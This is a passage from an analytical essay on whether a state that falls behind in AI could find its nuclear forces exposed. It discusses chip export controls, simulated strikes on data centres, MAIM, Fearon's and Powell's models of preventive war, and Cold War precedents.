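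A hidden breakthrough is the most dangerous of these cases, because the threatened state may never learn that it needs to adapt. In the table, it notices after six years, perhaps through a spy. If its AI were as good as its rival's, its own researchers might make the same discovery and realise what the rival could do with it. A lagging state is less likely to get that warning.

A state that is behind in AI can still reduce the danger by adapting before it has any warning. Crews can routinely vary their routes, keep off the radio and move decoys around, though this causes more wear, more accidents and less contact with headquarters. A rival that had learned the old patterns would have to learn new ones, and some of what it believed about the launchers' positions would already be out of date.

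## Does it matter how a state lost its AI, and for how long?

Nets, decoys and unpredictable routes protect a state's forces however it fell behind. But the state has to put off measures that need good software until it has good AI again, so the length of the setback matters. The cause matters too, because leaders will think differently about a rival that has bombed their data centres than about one with better engineers.

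| How the state falls behind | What its leaders can infer about the rival | How visible it is | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Very little, because the rival may only want to make money | Anyone can compare public models, but not secret military ones | The state can copy, steal or download better models |
| Denial of chips and models | The rival wants the state to stay behind, for reasons that may be defensive | Obvious, because governments publish export rules | A new rule can restore supplies quickly, but building chip factories takes years |
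| Cyber sabotage | The rival will attack if it can do so quietly | Perhaps invisible, because a failed cooling system may look like an accident | Often quick, if the state has backups |
| Bombing of data centres | The rival will risk a war | Obvious | It depends on whether the state can get new chips |

### Slower progress and the loss of chips

A state that falls behind because its own progress is slow has the least reason to suspect hostile intent. China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings, and the American companies would want that lead even if nuclear weapons didn't exist. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to another Brookings article. Nobody could hide spending on that scale, but Chinese leaders can't tell from it whether the US Navy is getting better at finding submarines.

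Denial is different because a rival government chooses it. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the American rule that closed this gap on 19 November. A data centre now needs a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" compute to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Because officials feared that chips would end up in China, exporters also need licences to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

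A rule gives data centres until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business by early December. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. The rule doesn't remove those chips, and SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training their models in China.

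The rule may hurt China's companies more than its armed forces. A commercial lab such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, might take longer to develop each new model if it could no longer rent chips abroad. The Chinese military could probably get priority access to chips inside China if it needed them.

The United States can also reverse its export controls. In January 2026 it loosened them by agreeing to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, lists Nvidia's H200 among the chips that could qualify. Ten months later the United States tightened the controls again. A lagging state can't count on another reversal when it plans its nuclear forces.

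BIS (2026), the Commerce Department office that issued the rule, gave two defensive reasons for it, stopping companies from getting round existing controls and protecting national security. A suspicious reader in Beijing could find more ambitious reasons in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that America and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, partly because AI may soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. Anthropic doesn't make American policy, but that may not reassure Chinese planners.

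Being cut off from chips is still less urgent than being cut off from fuel. Japan's oil stocks shrank every day after the American embargo of 1941, but the chips China already owns will keep working for years.

### What bombing would destroy

A growing industry can replace bombed compute surprisingly fast, even though the damage looks hard to reverse. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and the total doubles every year, so it expects 100 new units next year and 200 the year after. If bombs destroy 90 units, the country is back where it was more than three years earlier. But if the new units still arrive, it has 110 after one year and 310 after two, instead of 400, which puts it only about four months behind schedule.

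How quickly the country recovers depends on the deliveries. If the rival also cut them to 20 units a year, the country would need four and a half years just to get back to 100. The harm from bombing would therefore last much longer in a state already under chip controls.

A published simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute found a similar pattern. It combined forecasts of chip supply with a model of how compute speeds up AI research, and estimated how long each strike would delay *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute caused very little delay. Destroying the handful of factories that make advanced chips caused up to almost ten times as much delay, but only if the attack came before the defender had installed most of the chips it needed.

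The most severe scenario combined both attacks and then destroyed 90 per cent of new compute every month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The author roughly estimates that strikes in general would cause a delay of one to five years. A delay of several years would require hitting dozens of targets.

These results depend on assumptions that favour the victim. It keeps building at full speed, with government money if private investors are scared off, and the bombs hit only compute, so its researchers survive. In the simulation, giving nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the country's best laboratory almost cancelled out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. Such rationing could help a navy even more, since sonar software probably needs much less compute than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

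The simulation is about reaching superintelligence first, so it doesn't estimate how far the victim would lag behind its rival in finding or hiding submarines. Its range of one to five years is best treated as a rough guide to how long rebuilding might take.

Bombing also can't eliminate a model if somebody has a copy elsewhere. A trained model is a file of numbers, its *weights*, and a developer who releases an *open-weight* model lets anyone download that file. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable models that anyone in the world can download. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) reports that American companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase now run Chinese models. Copies running in California would survive even if an attacker destroyed every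 data centre in China.

Stealing or copying newer American models would also help China recover, if it still had the chips to run them. A surviving copy of an older model could keep sorting sonar recordings or designing decoys as well as it did on the day of the attack, but it wouldn't improve by itself while the rival's sensors and software got better.

### How long the setback has to last

A lost data centre endangers a deterrent only if the victim is still recovering when its rival gets the ability to track its forces. Suppose the victim regains the AI it needs after *s* years, takes another *a* years to turn it into working countermeasures, and faces a rival whose tracking becomes usable after *u* years. The window of vulnerability then lasts

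s + a − u

years, and it opens only if *s* is greater than *u* − *a*. This is the time the rival needs to field its tracking, less the time the victim needs to adapt.

Suppose an attack sets a state's AI back two years, its rival's new sensors take ten years to build, and countermeasures take three. The state recovers its AI in year 2 and has its countermeasures in year 5, halfway through the rival's programme. Even a seven-year loss would not leave its second strike exposed, because the countermeasures would be ready in year 10, when the sensors are.

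If the victim needed new submarines that took fifteen years to build, the calculation would give a seven-year window. Five of those years would exist even without the attack, because the rival needs only ten. The attack adds the other two only if construction has to wait for the AI to recover, and it may not, since shipyards built submarines long before AI existed.

The table keeps the three years for countermeasures and varies the rest. All the numbers are invented.

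| What happens | Victim has the AI it needs | Countermeasures ready | Rival's tracking usable | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, two-year setback | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | none |
| The same attack, but the rival's programme is secretly almost finished | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| Three attacks, two years apart | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 10 | none |
| Four attacks, two years apart | Year 8 | Year 11 | Year 10 | 1 year |
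| Attacks every two years without end | never | never | Year 10 | stays open |
| Chip controls halve the speed of progress | Year 8 | Year 11 | Year 10 | 1 year |

In the last row, the state needs AI it would normally have in four years. If chip controls halve its rate of progress, it needs eight years instead. A chip rule that slowed a state this much and stayed in force could therefore harm its deterrent as much as four bombing campaigns. This assumes the state finds no way around the rule in eight years, which seems unlikely given how many chips have already reached China and how often the rules have changed.

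Repeated strikes are the worst case, but they are hard to sustain. Each one gives a nuclear-armed victim a new reason to retaliate, and after the first, the victim would probably move its chips into smaller or underground sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient as an alternative to racing. A lagging state could do the same. If it halved its recovery time, an attacker would have to strike twice as often to keep it from recovering.

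The sum may be too reassuring if AI speeds up AI research. A rival that kept working during the victim's two lost years could pull further ahead every month, and AI that could hide submarines in year 0 might be useless against the rival's sensors in year 2. The victim would then have to match the rival's progress as well as rebuild, so *s* could be much longer than rebuilding alone would take. This is the best reason for a state to worry about a short setback, but it holds only if the lead keeps growing, which is uncertain while models remain so easy to copy.

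Leaders will also act on their own guess about how long the loss will last. After a first attack, they can estimate how long it will take to replace the ruined buildings, but to predict how many more attacks will follow, they have to judge what the attacker wants.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to cripple the project to avoid being dominated. They argue that fear of this should stop states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

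Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the attacks that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind as cyberattacks on data centres and, if necessary, physical strikes on the compute and power supplies that AI training needs. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

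RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a game to show why states might sabotage each other even if neither wants to. Both economies grow fastest if neither state sabotages the other, but each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so in a single round both sabotage. The situation is less stable if AI breakthroughs can produce "wonder weapons" or if a pre-emptive strike is possible.

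Sabotage on both sides does little harm to a nuclear deterrent. If each state loses two years, the victim's countermeasures are still ready in year 5, but the rival's tracking is delayed from year 10 to year 12. This increases the victim's margin from five years to seven.

But the attacker may keep its own AI. MAIM is meant to stop any one state from getting a monopoly, and an attack that cripples only the lagging state's AI brings the leading state closer to one. The victim's leaders would have to explain why a rival that was already ahead had risked a war to get further ahead. One explanation would be that the rival was preparing for a disarming first strike some years later, and the rival could not easily disprove it.

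They might also see the attack as part of a conventional war. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, thinks data infrastructure will be essential for connecting missile defences, long-range weapons and drones. A state that ran its forces this way would have lost military equipment as well as civilian services such as chatbots. If the bombs fell far inland, it would also have learned that the air defences protecting its mobile launchers from enemy drones could fail.

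In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

### How Chinese readers heard about an American study

In August 2026 CNAS published a study of what might happen if the United States or China came close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. According to press accounts, its author, Jacob Stokes, urged Washington to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, but some readers disputed that interpretation of the study.

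The summary and recommendations of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advise the American government to rehearse the circumstances in which it might "intervene" against a Chinese AGI programme, and to prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds first. They don't mention strikes, but "intervene" could cover many actions, including bombing. The recommendations also include diplomatic channels with China on AI. The study argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power. If that is right, a rival would take longer to become able to track a state's nuclear forces, and the victim of an attack on its AI would have more time to recover.

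The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) gave its readers a simpler version of the study. Its headline was "Utterly reckless: US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres", and it said the study was pushing technological competition towards a hot war. Chinese leaders have better sources, but if an attack came, many people around them would already have heard that Americans had been planning it.

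### Could a limited strike reassure its victim?

A defender of MAIM could reply that the attacker should hit a few data centres, announce that it has no further targets, and offer to halt its own AI programme under the same limits. The victim would then have some evidence that the attacker wanted restraint on both sides.

How much the victim can learn about the attacker's motive depends on whether it can check if the attacker has halted its own AI programme. Suppose the victim's leaders initially think that restraint and dominance are equally likely motives. They also believe that an attacker seeking restraint would halt 80 per cent of the time, and one seeking dominance only 10 per cent of the time. If they confirm that the attacker has carried on, their estimate of the chance that it wants dominance rises to 82 per cent, while if they confirm that it has halted, their estimate of the chance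 that it wants restraint rises to 89 per cent.

Now suppose nobody can inspect the attacker's data centres, so an attacker that wanted dominance could announce a halt and carry on in secret. If it would do that 60 per cent of the time, the announcement raises the estimated chance of restraint only from 50 to 57 per cent. (All these percentages are invented.) Most of the reassurance comes from inspection, and a state that has just been bombed is unlikely to trust much that it can't check.

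The size of the strike is also a problem. The victim might see a few explosions as a limited action, but in the simulation they gained the attacker very little time. To gain several years, the attacker would have to hit dozens of targets across the country, which the victim would be very unlikely to see as limited.

Even an honest halt could leave the victim worse off. An attacker that began seven months ahead and set its victim back two years would halt with a lead of two years and seven months. To reassure the victim, it would have to stay halted until the victim caught up. It would also have to stop using its existing AI to hunt for submarines and missile trucks. The victim would have trouble verifying this, since no navy is likely to let a rival inspect its submarine-hunting software.

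## When does expected weakness make it rational to attack now?

A lagging state that can't check its rival's intentions has to plan for what the rival will be able to do. The political scientist Jack Levy, in a 1987 article on declining power, called the resulting urge to fight early the preventive motivation. A declining state fears that it will have to fight later on worse terms, or that its rival will extract concessions without fighting. Levy treated this as a motive rather than a kind of war, because many states have it and don't attack. Stephen Van Evera argued in his 1999 book *Causes of War* that windows of vulnerability also harm diplomacy, because a state that expects to weaken hurries to settle its disputes and takes bigger risks to do so.

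Fear of decline doesn't explain why a war would be rational, because both sides would do better to agree now on roughly the outcome a war would produce and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions, then asked what could stop sensible leaders from reaching it.

### Promises that expire

Fearon argues that states fight preventive wars because nobody can enforce a deal about what a rising rival will do with its new strength, not merely because the rival is growing. Suppose the leading state promises never to use AI to hunt the lagging state's submarines. It may be sincere, but in ten years it will be stronger and no court will be able to hold it to its word. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but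 both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to AI and give two reasons why promises would be especially weak. First, a penalty that looks severe today could look trivial to a state that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, leaders and their aims change. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the present American president, they would have to guess how the next three would act. Patell and Guest add that an adversary may expect overwhelming power to make any government more aggressive.

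A promise might also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

### Powell's condition

The risk that a rival will break a promise matters only if a state would lose a lot by trusting it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how much a state must expect to lose, and how fast, before it prefers to fight.

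Suppose two states share something worth 1 unit a year, such as influence over a region. Either can start a war in which the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a tenth of its value. The two are evenly matched this year. Next year, the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 80 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The discount factor: what 1 unit next year is worth today | 0.95 |
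| B | The value today of everything the states can share, now and in future, which is 1 / (1 − δ) | 20 |
| M₁(t) | What the rising state can expect from fighting this year | 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 |
| M₂(t) | What the declining state can expect from fighting this year | 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 |
| M₁(t+1) | What the rising state could expect from fighting next year | 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4 |

To keep the peace, the rising state has to offer the declining state a deal worth at least 9. It can hand over all of this year's unit. But from next year it could get 14.4 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. It can credibly promise only the remaining 5.6, which is worth 5.32 today. Its best offer is 6.32, so the declining state attacks, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength.

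In general, Powell's condition for war is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state gains by next year, 13.68 − 9 = 4.68. The right side is how much the two states together lose by fighting, 20 − 18 = 2. War follows because the shift in power is larger than the loss from fighting.

Now suppose the rising state's chance of winning still goes from 50 to 80 per cent, but by three points a year over ten years. In the first year, the left side is only about 0.06. The rising state has a decade to make concessions to its rival before the shift is complete. If it conceded nearly everything during that time, its offer would be worth almost 11 to the declining state, which is better than fighting. The declining state would get most of this before it had to rely on a promise.

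The example depends on how patient the leaders are. If they discounted the future by 2 per cent a year instead of 5, ten years of concessions would matter less relative to a permanent loss, and the declining state would fight over the slow shift too. Applying Powell's condition one year at a time would not reveal this. A slow decline is therefore safer than a fast one, but it can still lead to war.

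When leaders care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition takes a simpler form:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a rise of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. But if war destroys half or more, no rise is enough, because Δ can't be larger than 1. A large nuclear war would destroy more than half of what nearly any government values, so on this arithmetic no state should start one merely to avoid decline. A preventive attack on a nuclear rival could make sense only if the attacker expected to avoid a nuclear war, for instance by bombing only data centres.

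Such an attack fits the theory less well, however, because war in Powell's model eliminates the loser, and that ends the promise problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting could solve the problem if both states survive. After losing some data centres, the leading state would still have its engineers, submarines and nuclear weapons, and it would also have a new grievance.

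Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may fight if deterrence, year after year, costs more than it expects to lose by trying to remove the threat. A lagging state would be close to this position if Pimpale is right about the cost-exchange ratio.

### Slow progress can expose a force quickly

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks AI will probably shift power gradually. He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive in different fields at different times. Many of its benefits would take years to reach factories and armed forces, so no single moment would force a state to choose between war and defeat. He notes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect to fall suddenly and badly behind. He accepts that a single sharp threshold could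 change this.

Nuclear forces may have such a threshold even if AI does not, because a disarming first strike has to find nearly everything. Suppose a state has five missile submarines at sea, and its rival's chance of tracking each one rises steadily by 10 points a year, from 50 to 90 per cent. If the chances are independent, the chance of tracking all five at once rises like this:

| Year | Chance of tracking each submarine | Chance of tracking all five |
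|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 70% | 17% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% |
| 4 | 90% | 59% |

The rival gains 5 points in the first year and 26 in the last, although its sensors improve at the same rate throughout. The evidence on sonar suggests that real progress against submarines will be much slower. Still, the nuclear balance may not shift gradually even if AI advances along the gradual path Mazarr describes.

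A state may also be unable to tell how fast the balance is shifting. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work Political Violence at a Glance discusses, argue that the shifts most likely to cause war usually come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A rival that can see the investment can deter it by threatening to attack, so war becomes a danger mainly when the rival can't tell whether the investment is happening. This would make a satellite network built in public less dangerous than a secret improvement in sonar software. But secrecy can also make an attack less likely, because leaders who see no sign of a programme may do nothing.

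### When would an attack pay?

Powell's states know exactly how strong each will be next year, whereas a lagging state would have to gamble. Let

- q be the chance that its nuclear forces will become exposed if it does nothing,
- s the chance that attacking now would prevent this,
- H the harm that exposure would do,
- e the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and
- L the loss from that war.

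On average, the attack saves q × s × H and costs e × L. It pays only if

q × s × H > e × L

| Chance of exposure (q) | Chance that attacking prevents it (s) | Harm of exposure (H) | Attack pays only if the chance of nuclear war (e) is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | As bad as nuclear war | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | As bad as nuclear war | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | A twentieth as bad | 1.25% |
| 20% | 50% | A twentieth as bad | 0.5% |

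The 20 per cent for s reflects how quickly a growing industry can replace bombed computers. Nobody can say whether bombing a nuclear power's data centres has a 0.5 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. A leader could be quite wrong about this chance and still make the right decision in the first two rows, but in the last row an error of one percentage point could make a terrible attack look sensible.

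The calculation also leaves out everything short of nuclear war. Suppose H and L are both 1, q is 0.2, s is 0.5 and e is 0.08. The attack is worth 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. If it were certain to bring conventional retaliation a fiftieth as harmful as nuclear war, the gain would disappear. The gain would also disappear if the state bought enough decoys to cut the chance of exposure from 20 to 16 per cent.

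The leading state can also remove the gain from attacking by making exposure look less harmful. In this example, attacking is worthwhile only if H is above 0.8, so the leading state needs to lower its rival's estimate of the harm by only a little more than a fifth. Patell and Guest make a similar argument. A promise of restraint would probably fail against an adversary that was certain of American dominance and its abuse. Real adversaries are likely to doubt whether such dominance is possible, whether America will achieve it, and whether America would want to use it against them, so an imperfect promise might be enough to keep them from attacking. If they expect the lead to be temporary, the promise needs to last only until they catch up.

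### Waiting for better information

The state could also wait and learn more. Suppose H and L are still 1 and e is still 0.08, and the 20 per cent chance of exposure is the average of two possibilities. Either the rival's sensors will never work, so q is 0, or they are promising, so q is 0.4. The state's leaders think these are equally likely and will learn which is true after a year.

If they wait, they avoid a pointless attack in the half of cases where the sensors don't work. But a year later, the rival may have buried its data centres or copied its models to more places, making an attack less likely to succeed.

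| Chance that an attack works after a year | Value of attacking if the sensors are promising | Value of waiting, averaged over both cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

Attacking now is worth 0.02. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of successful prevention falls from 50 to 40 per cent, equally good if it falls to 30, and worse if it falls further. A large enough fall can make it rational to attack now, even though no submarine is in danger this year or next.

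The table assumes that the leaders learn the truth. If their spies are right only three times out of four, a report that the sensors are promising raises q to 0.3 instead of 0.4. Waiting is then worth only 0.02, no better than attacking at once, even if the chance of success falls no further than 40 per cent. Poor intelligence makes an attack more likely to be a mistake and makes waiting less useful.

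Better information doesn't always favour peace. When the leaders in the example learn that the sensors are promising, the value of an attack rises from 0.02 now to 0.08 in the second row. Powell criticises theories in which wars happen only because states are unsure about each other. Sometimes a state fights because it has learned enough to prefer war to living with its rival, as he thinks Britain did in 1939.

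### How bad would exposure be?

H could be close to L or only a twentieth of it, depending on what the rival would do with an exposed force. Most academics think a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, but supporters of damage limitation in the US government dispute this.

These views differ less in peacetime than they seem to. Suppose an American president can strike first and lose two cities to the surviving warheads, or hold back and lose twenty if the enemy strikes first. If he considers only the number of cities lost, a first strike makes sense when he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 10 per cent. In a calm year the chance is far lower, so he has no reason to strike, but in a severe crisis he might believe it was higher.

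If a president thinks losing two cities is almost as bad as losing twenty, he should not strike first unless he is nearly certain that the enemy will fire. Academics take this view of the losses, and most presidents probably would too. But the lagging state has to guess what a future president would think, and American targeting policy gives it reason to worry. Its own officers might also want to fire first in a crisis, which would make the attack the president fears more likely. The lagging state's vulnerability would therefore do most of its harm in a crisis, perhaps years after it became vulnerable.

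Exposure might also do harm without any shooting. In an invented example, exposure brings a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack and a 30 per cent chance that the rival forces concessions a tenth as harmful as nuclear war. The expected harm is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05 of L, the twentieth used above, and more than half of it comes from coercion.

Fearon returned to these questions thirty years after his original article, in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks coercion has narrow limits. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger of two great powers could win a war even if it cared less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker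 state can win if it cares more.

Fearon's example is North Korea. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but this has not noticeably helped it make Kim Jong Un stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon mentions a weakness of this example in a note. Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to devastate it with conventional missiles, so Kim would be dangerous to attack even if he lost his nuclear weapons.

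The auction also favours the state that cares more only while that state can still bid. A state with vulnerable nuclear forces could still threaten nuclear war over its own survival, because its rival could never be quite sure of destroying them all. The threat would be less convincing in a dispute over something both sides wanted, such as Taiwan. Coercion may therefore be a serious danger for a state with ambitions beyond its borders, but much less so for one that only wants to survive.

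### Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike

Fearon also argues that q is small. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he doubts that AI could provide either against a state whose forces are well arranged. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If a plan had 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and all of them had to succeed, the plan would work only about 37 per cent of the time. A real attacker would have backups, and Fearon accepts that it could tolerate some small failures. But he doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without real attacks to learn from.

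He adds that the threatened state would have many ways to respond without advanced AI of its own. It could move submarines into a lake, where enemy submarines couldn't follow them. A colleague suggested Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China. It could hide weapons on the seabed, as some analysts think Russia may plan to do with Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo. It could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the rival's country along drug trafficking routes.

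Such measures would protect a country's ability to retaliate but create alarming risks. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports would face one of the worst crises in history. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore a second strike could be dangerous. His conclusion also applies only to well-arranged forces, and China keeps its mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime. He makes a good case that China could fix this without leading in AI, but not that it already has.

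Applying his 1995 theory, Fearon accepts that states can't bind themselves to keep promises, but denies that AI will shift military power between nuclear states enough for that inability to cause a war. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike merely because the odds of success have improved. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

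Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also reject Fearon's doubts about the value of planning for superintelligence when nobody can say exactly what it would be, because a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't help a government estimate q.

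### Would leaders actually attack?

In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applied it to three scenarios. They assumed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

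The difference between these two cases fits the sum above. A state that already had AGI would know its value and might have new weapons that made an attack more likely to succeed. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act earlier, based on a forecast. The lagging state may therefore have more reason to expect an attack on its data centres than to launch one. The simulated strikes on compute showed that it could recover from such an attack if its chip supply survived.

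Other writers think war is more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 theory and concludes that secrecy and, especially, unreliable promises create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. Fearon's theory can support both conclusions because it explains why a large, fast shift in power is dangerous but doesn't predict whether AI will cause one.

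Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaders would act. Officials with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also think leaders might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very fast.

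METR's finding that Anthropic's AI research had roughly doubled in speed falls well short of that, but it might make officials less inclined to dismiss the idea. Their reaction depends largely on what they infer from such reports. A doubling in the speed of AI research doesn't mean that submarine tracking is improving twice as fast, although a worried defence minister might assume that it does.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about the speed and effects of AI matter more than the reality. He also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results and try to put them to use faster. Bombing the American laboratories would then destroy the source of China's progress. This strategy makes most sense while the gap is small and copying is easy. If American companies became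 much better at guarding their models, China would lose the benefit of copying them, and with it a good reason not to attack the laboratories.

The newsletter Import AI drew an awkward lesson from RAND's work on preventive attack. If leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, experts who explain the technology to them may be making war more likely. The newsletter considers it an open question whether officials should be kept uninformed, though most people would call that crazy. But officials who knew nothing about the technology would have no reason to start building decoys. A useful briefing would need to cover both how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to track five submarines at once.

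## Have nuclear powers attacked because they expected to become vulnerable?

No nuclear power has attacked another because it expected its own forces to become vulnerable. But leaders have had this fear, or one close to it, several times since 1945, and declassified records show that some seriously considered attacking. Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, did attack in 1941, when it expected to grow weaker.

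| Case | What leaders feared | How soon | What they considered | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–54 | Soviet bombs that could destroy American cities | About five years | Preventive war | Rearmed |
| Soviet Union, 1961–62 | An American strike on its few long-range missiles | At any time | Ways to catch up quickly | Sent missiles to Cuba |
| United States, 1963–64 | A Chinese bomb | One or two years | Air strikes and sabotage | Let China test it |
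| Soviet Union, 1969 | A hostile China with a growing nuclear force | Some years | Strikes on Chinese nuclear sites | Opened border talks |
| United States, mid-1970s to 1983 | The loss of its missile silos | The early 1980s | New missiles and missile defence | Built new missiles |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | The loss of most of its second strike | The mid-1990s | Decoys, anti-satellite weapons, unusual missiles | Adapted and negotiated |
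| Japan, 1941 | Running out of oil | About two years | Concessions or war | Attacked |

### The United States and the first Soviet bombs

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, though leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against American ideals.

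The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A few months later Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret paper on American strategy. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the danger of war had risen considerably since the previous autumn. His team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. They discussed preventive war and rejected it.

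By June 1950 the United States had a large nuclear advantage. It had almost 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them, while the Soviet Union could reach America only with one-way bomber flights or bombs smuggled into harbours on merchant ships. But the advantage was not enough to win a war quickly. Holloway describes a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff which concluded that the Soviet Union would remain undefeated even after atomic bombs hit seventy of its cities.

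In a public speech in August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a war to secure peace. The State Department disowned the speech, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in "A 'Wasting Asset'" that such thinking went well beyond a few outspoken officials. He also found that expecting the balance to shift could make officials more cautious. In the winter of 1950–51, with American forces tied down in Korea and rearmament only beginning, officials wanted to postpone any showdown until the United States was stronger.

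President Eisenhower asked in a 1953 memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 he asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. By the end of that year, his official policy ruled out preventive war.

A state lagging in AI would have much less reason to attack than Eisenhower had, because its rival could retaliate with thousands of warheads. But Eisenhower also had less to fear from waiting, because he expected to lose a nuclear advantage, not the ability to retaliate.

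### Exposure and the Cuban missile crisis

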